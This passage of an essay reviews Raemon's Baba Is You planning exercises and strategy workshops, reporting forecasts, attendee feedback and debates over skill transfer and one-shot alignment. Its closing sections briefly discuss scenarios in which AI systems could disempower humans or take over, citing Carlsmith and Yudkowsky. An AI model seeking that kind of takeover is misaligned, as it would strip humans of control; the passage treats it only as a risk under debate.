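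The most detailed record comes from someone who worked alone one February, having already played the game's first area. They aimed to be right on the first try with about 90 percent confidence. The first level took 45 minutes of planning and play and the second took 40, with another 20 minutes of reflection after each. On both, the player's first idea would have failed, but they could tell it wasn't good enough and kept looking until they found one that worked. The third level was easy. The player found five candidate solutions and gave each a 65 to 90 percent chance of working, and all five worked.

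Those five forecasts score between 0.01 and 0.12, far better than the junior researchers' 0.49. But five solutions to one level all depend on the same understanding of its rules, so they are closer to one good forecast than to five. The level was also easy, while the researchers' levels were hard. A fair comparison would need both sides to plan the same level with the same amount of experience.

Even without scores, players can use their logs to find mistakes they repeat across levels. The Timaeus researcher who wrote *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop* did three levels over two sessions. By livelogging and then thinking back over all three levels, they later realized that the same blind spot had caused trouble in each. Once they felt sure enough that the world worked a certain way, they stopped considering anything else. A probability on each step helps with this kind of review,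 because the player can start with the beliefs they marked as nearly certain and got wrong.

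## How to judge whether it helps with alignment research

The exercise could make someone better at Baba Is You without making them better at anything else. Raemon designed workshops to address this risk. Participants solved puzzles on the first day and then, while the habits were fresh, applied them to their own plans.

### From the puzzle to participants' own plans

*“Fractal Strategy” workshop report* describes the first of these workshops, which took four days in 2024. Attendees sent Raemon their plans for the next week or two and for the next one to six months beforehand. They spent the first day on problems with quick answers: a Baba Is You level, a graduate-level science question that they worked on until they were 95 percent confident, and a strategy game called *Luck Be a Landlord*, in which they estimated what each choice was worth. They recorded predictions about all of it.

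On the second day, participants wrote at least two big-picture plans that they found compelling. On the third, they chose their own exercises in the morning and spent the afternoon doing real work on their best alternative plan, because people find it easier to switch to a plan that already feels real. They finished by planning the following week and predicting which of the new habits they would keep.

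Forecasting is harder outside a game. A level has obvious steps to assign probabilities to, but Raemon found that the easiest things to predict about a real project are rarely useful. It helps to ask what you would physically observe if the plan were failing or mattered less than you thought. For example, a researcher about to spend three months building a tool could predict whether any colleague will be using it after one month. According to Raemon, most of the immediate benefit comes from finding the right question, while assigning a probability matters more in the long run, by improving calibration.

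### What attendees reported

Nine people came and two dropped out. Eight people rated how worthwhile the workshop was from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "about the same" as whatever else they could have been doing. The average was 5.5, with two ratings of 4 and none lower. They had paid $200 and said they would have paid about $800 on average.

Nobody made a major change to a long-term plan, though Raemon wasn't sure one workshop could realistically achieve that. One person's original plan became a later step in a new one. Another realized that they needed a vacation. Two people ended up with basically no concrete plan, after spending much of the time on how they make plans.

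These figures are for the whole workshop, which included coaching and several days for participants to think about their own work. They might have valued those days just as much without any puzzles.

Raemon asked the same question about price six months later and gives the answers in *The Cognitive Bootcamp Agreement*, a document for people considering a later workshop. Three people raised their figure to $2,000. One of them had since made an important change to their plans, but thought the workshop's share of the credit could be worth anything from nothing to $10,000. Two people probably lowered theirs. One went from $1,500 to zero after realizing that they had been too burned out to benefit and that the workshop might even have hurt them. The average still rose, to about $1,100. The second workshop's initial average was lower, at $540.

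Raemon charges money partly because it makes self-deception harder. This is sensible, but what people say they would have paid measures how they judge their own experience, not whether their research improved. In *The Cognitive Bootcamp Agreement*, Raemon acknowledges that the workshops don't yet have a strong empirical track record, and says that anyone who finds the curriculum intuitively unconvincing shouldn't particularly believe in it.

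The research lead at Timaeus who found the same blind spot behind their trouble on three levels attended the workshop of 4–6 October 2024, which Raemon had shortened to two and a half days. In *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*, they guess that a few weeks of metastrategic brainstorming and similar practice had saved them days of work, counting time they expected to save over the next few months. They could also easily imagine having saved months if they had thoroughly absorbed the lessons at the start of the year.

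This is the most direct report from a working alignment researcher, and it is encouraging. But the number of days saved is an estimate, based on imagining how the same months would have gone otherwise. The researcher was also enthusiastic about deliberate practice before attending, so a more sceptical attendee might have benefited less.

Raemon ran six workshops in all, for about four people each. About two years after the 2023 post that began the project, follow-up answers from the second and third workshops were still coming in and looked likely to be lower than those from the first. Raemon had come to think that a few days is too short to form new habits, and was considering a month-long programme combining research with frequent check-ins. Someone who later nominated *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* for LessWrong's annual review was glad of the work but had the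 impression that Raemon hadn't continued it.

Raemon also learned from running the workshops that people should not attend unless they control their own projects, can sit down and follow through on a decision, and are self-aware enough to notice approaching burnout. Raemon says this rules out a lot of people. Many junior researchers are probably among them, since someone whose supervisor chooses their projects has few plans of their own to improve.

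### Does the skill carry over?

A reader of *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop* asked how anyone could know that the practice transfers. The reader argued that deliberate practice works best when it closely resembles the real task, but most of the workshop's problems were simple and constrained, with clear feedback. The reader would be convinced if the techniques got people unstuck on big problems they had struggled with for a while.

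Raemon replied that this had happened to Raemon too, and reported now basically never feeling stuck on impossible-looking problems, but added that people can easily fool themselves about this. A prediction Raemon had made six months earlier was better evidence. Raemon had put only a 10 percent chance on suggesting to a colleague, in the week before the deadline, that they make several plans and pick the best one. Raemon did so more than once that week, so at least one habit had lasted and spread to Raemon's job. The prediction didn't cover whether the colleagues' plans got any better.

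Raemon had doubts about transfer from the beginning. *Rationality Research Report* describes the research on intelligence and transfer as discouraging. As Raemon understood it, attempts to raise general intelligence have basically failed, and the demonstrations of transfer Raemon had heard about were weak. Raemon had also become good at a calibration game after a couple of hours, but the skill didn't carry over very well to predictions about things Raemon cared about.

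Even so, it seemed like common sense to Raemon that strategy must be learnable. One possible explanation is that intelligence tests allow at most a couple of minutes per question, so they would miss a skill that only matters on problems long enough to need a plan. Raemon imagined a test in which each question would take a smart person at least an hour and come from a different field. Ideally, other people would write the questions, so that the trainer couldn't teach to the test even by accident. Comparing trained and untrained people on such a test would be far more informative than asking them what a workshop was worth. Raemon wanted to aim for such a benchmark but thought a proper study would cost too much to be a competitive way of reducing existential risk.

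One commenter on the report argued in detail against the idea of a general problem-solving skill. In the commenter's view, brains start out flexible and then fill up with shortcuts that mostly work in one field, which is why knowing a dozen programming languages hardly helps anyone learn Chinese. The commenter granted that people in many fields break skills down into subskills, but argued that doing this well requires knowing which of the many possible subskills matter, and that this knowledge differs from field to field. If the method were a computer program, the commenter guessed, about 95 percent of it would be specific to the field, and practicing the remaining 5 percent would soon stop helping.

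Raemon answered that some habits are useful almost everywhere, such as asking what the goal is, what its main inputs are, and what would provide good feedback along the way. Raemon also pointed out that even if transfer is weak, some skills apply in more fields than others. Learning the piano helps a bit with other instruments, whereas algebra is useful in science, engineering and business.

Raemon and the commenter were closer to agreement by the end. The commenter suspected that general principles can raise the floor of people's work but not the ceiling, and Raemon called that a serious open question. Raemon also thought that most senior researchers already know these principles and sometimes think about them, but don't keep them in mind while working. If that is right, the exercise would help experienced people mainly as a reminder, which is a smaller and much more believable claim than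 that it teaches a new general ability.

Another commenter defended transfer with an argument from *Surfaces and Essences*, a book on analogy by Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander. In the usual experiments, people learn briefly about one situation and then fail to apply what they learned to another. Hofstadter and Sander reply that these people never understood the first situation deeply. Experts do see deep similarities, as when an economist notices supply and demand in an unexpected place. This is a fair objection to the experiments, but it only weakly supports a single afternoon of Baba Is You, because a newcomer's understanding after three hours is also shallow. It better supports repeating the exercise in different settings, as Raemon recommends.

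Another problem is that people design games. A commenter on *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report* argued that someone playing a strategy game for the first time does well largely by "reading the designer's mind". For example, healing abilities tend to be stronger than they look because designers share common human biases about them. Tricks like this work in many games but almost nowhere else. The commenter thought the problem disappears when players know all the rules and contents in advance.

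Most of a Baba Is You level follows from the rules on the screen, but a player who thinks "that PUSH block must be there for a reason" is also guessing what the designer intended. Alignment problems have no designer who left hints. Raemon agreed that many game skills don't transfer, but hoped that others would, such as making predictions at all and working out which things will matter. The debrief is a good time to separate the skills that might transfer from those that won't. If the clue a player missed was a hint from the designer, noticing it sooner next time won't help with research.

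Raemon later listed the skills that had seemed most general both in practice and on the job. They include patience, backchaining, and using paper or spreadsheets when a problem won't fit in one's head. Raemon thinks backchaining matters more for existential risk, where relatively few outcomes count as winning, than for startups, where many people can do fine by pursuing whatever seems promising.

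### What the failed predictions imply for alignment

Raemon took the nine failed predictions as a warning to all alignment researchers. Theorists should be scared because they get little or no feedback when they are wrong. Experimentalists get plenty of feedback from current AI systems, but it's unclear how much applies to superintelligent ones, and much of their work also makes AI more capable. Either group can feel that it is making progress without getting closer to safety. Raemon admitted that "be scared" isn't very useful advice, and was more hopeful about researchers who list the assumptions their work depends on and ask what they would do if those were false.

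Alignment researcher John Wentworth used the trials in a harsher argument, *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), in which he claims that most of the field works on what is easy, like a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. One of his examples is an imaginary newcomer, Carol, who wants to find out what an AI system knows even when its sensors might be giving false readings. She briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to start, and flinches away. She then rationalizes this, perhaps by introducing a simplifying assumption and saying that the problem is impossible without it. Wentworth writes that Raemon's workshop "apparently reproduced this phenomenon very reliably".

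The exercise only partly resembles the problem Wentworth describes. Raemon's participants tested their convenient assumptions and found out within minutes that they were wrong, whereas Carol may never find out, which is why her case is worrying. The participants also kept working on the hard level, so the trials don't show people retreating to easier problems, which is Wentworth's main complaint. Wentworth doesn't recommend exercises as the cure, either. He has tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study, so he would rather recruit people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc.

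One later reviewer of the post thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a correct choice of tractable problems. Another found the idea of flinching insightful but objected to the assumption that researchers must always work backwards from the big problem, arguing that people with well-developed research taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity.

A critic of Raemon's post argued that if the trials show that people reason badly about unfamiliar domains, we should distrust confident predictions of doom as much as confident plans for safety. Defenders answered that people in the trials made a more specific mistake, believing an assumption because their plan depended on it, and that this is a reason to demand more evidence for plans in particular.

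One defender considered a safety plan that works only if ten separate things go right, each with a 30 percent chance of going wrong. The plan's chance of success is 0.7^10, or about 2.8 percent. On this view, even someone who is unsure about each part should expect the whole plan to fail. The defender compared alignment to computer security, where an attacker needs only one hole.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that alignment has this structure. If safety measures back each other up, the plan can survive one failure. And if a catastrophe requires several unlikely things to happen, the same multiplication makes it improbable. The trials can't show which is true, because every level had a solution and a single player trying to find it. Another commenter suggested that players would succeed on the first try much more often in a game about building bridges, where nothing is designed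 to trick them. Raemon acknowledged some confirmation bias in the original reading of the results, and came to think they should also make people gloomy about theoretical plans to get the hard part right on the first try.

### Whether to plan harder or change the problem

Some critics thought Raemon was training people for a situation they should avoid. One argued that almost all plans fail on the first try, so a problem that demands a complete plan and allows no second attempt is a sign to work on something else. Others replied that there may be no easier alternative, and that a problem can be worth attempting at very poor odds if enough is at stake. When someone brought up surgery and bomb disposal, the critic answered that even there a single mistake usually isn't fatal.

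Dmitry Vaintrob developed the objection in *Alignment is not all you need* (January 2025). He agreed that planning a whole level in advance is hard, but was annoyed that people took the lesson to be that they should try harder. He wrote that a better lesson is to work on preventing situations where we must solve a complex problem in one shot. Vaintrob would give up on scenarios in which researchers learn nothing new before the decisive step, because he thinks success there is basically impossible without superhuman help.

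He also thinks that detailed start-to-finish plans can do harm. Nobody knows much about what advanced AI will look like, so such a plan ties researchers to today's ideas in a field that changes within months. He would rather they improve their understanding first, and he sees many options between planning everything and acting at random.

Raemon replied that real plans won't run neatly from start to finish, but planning is still essential. Researchers should be able to explain how their work fits into something that solves the hard parts of the problem. Raemon tries to reason backwards from those parts while working forwards through nearby goals that give at least acceptable feedback. This means planning in detail up to the next results, sketching the rest on the assumption that nothing major changes, and expecting to change course. Someone who never imagines how the pieces fit together will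 probably waste effort in predictable ways.

Vaintrob answered that the two of them largely agreed and that other people's posts had annoyed him more, but he still had a reservation about which skill the exercise trains. At his middle-school chess club, people made a big deal of the rule against touching pieces while thinking. Strong players in friendly games moved them around all the time to show each other positions. They could have kept track of the positions in their heads, but they were strong because they had better ideas. He thinks science also advances mostly through better intuitions and ideas, and that keeping track of long sequences is more of a beginner's skill.

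This seems right about what the exercise leaves out, and it fits the Timaeus researcher's conclusion that quick, easy experiments are enormously powerful and that people take them for granted until they are gone. But Raemon told the Kitchener-Waterloo group that the exercise was more of a counterbalance for fields that lean toward experiment, and doesn't present it as a complete education in research. A theorist who rarely tests anything may need practice in running experiments instead.

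### Whether there will be a second try

How much first-try planning matters also depends on whether alignment allows only one critical try. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (June 2024), links the idea to the first point at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Before that point, people can learn from failures. Carlsmith leaves open whether such a point must come, and distinguishes several versions, including one in which a single AI agent could take over.

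*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* argues that clever precautions don't make a one-shot project repeatable. Its first example is Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars. Nobody could repair it in person, so its engineers had built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, they sent an update to help its failing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact.

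The essay also answers the argument that alignment will offer many small chances to learn. In 1940, France got many tries at fighting individual German soldiers but only one at the war. Its generals had learned from the previous war and built the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, but Germany attacked through a forested gap they had judged safe. This is a serious problem for Vaintrob's advice, because people can't always choose whether a project is one-shot.

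This doesn't mean that researchers should practice planning without experiments. NASA's engineers tested what they could on Earth and learned from earlier probes, and according to the essay, such efforts are why some missions succeed at all. Baba Is You players make their first attempt without that help. The exercise is therefore closest to the last stage of a NASA project, when testing is over and someone still has to ask what the tests might have missed.

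*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that AI could plausibly take over but rejects the argument that it almost certainly will. It replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group he co-founded, and puts Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of a takeover at more than 98 percent. The dispute is about how likely the attempt at alignment is to fail, not how many attempts there will be. A player with one attempt at an easy level will probably win, and we can't learn from the trials how hard alignment is.
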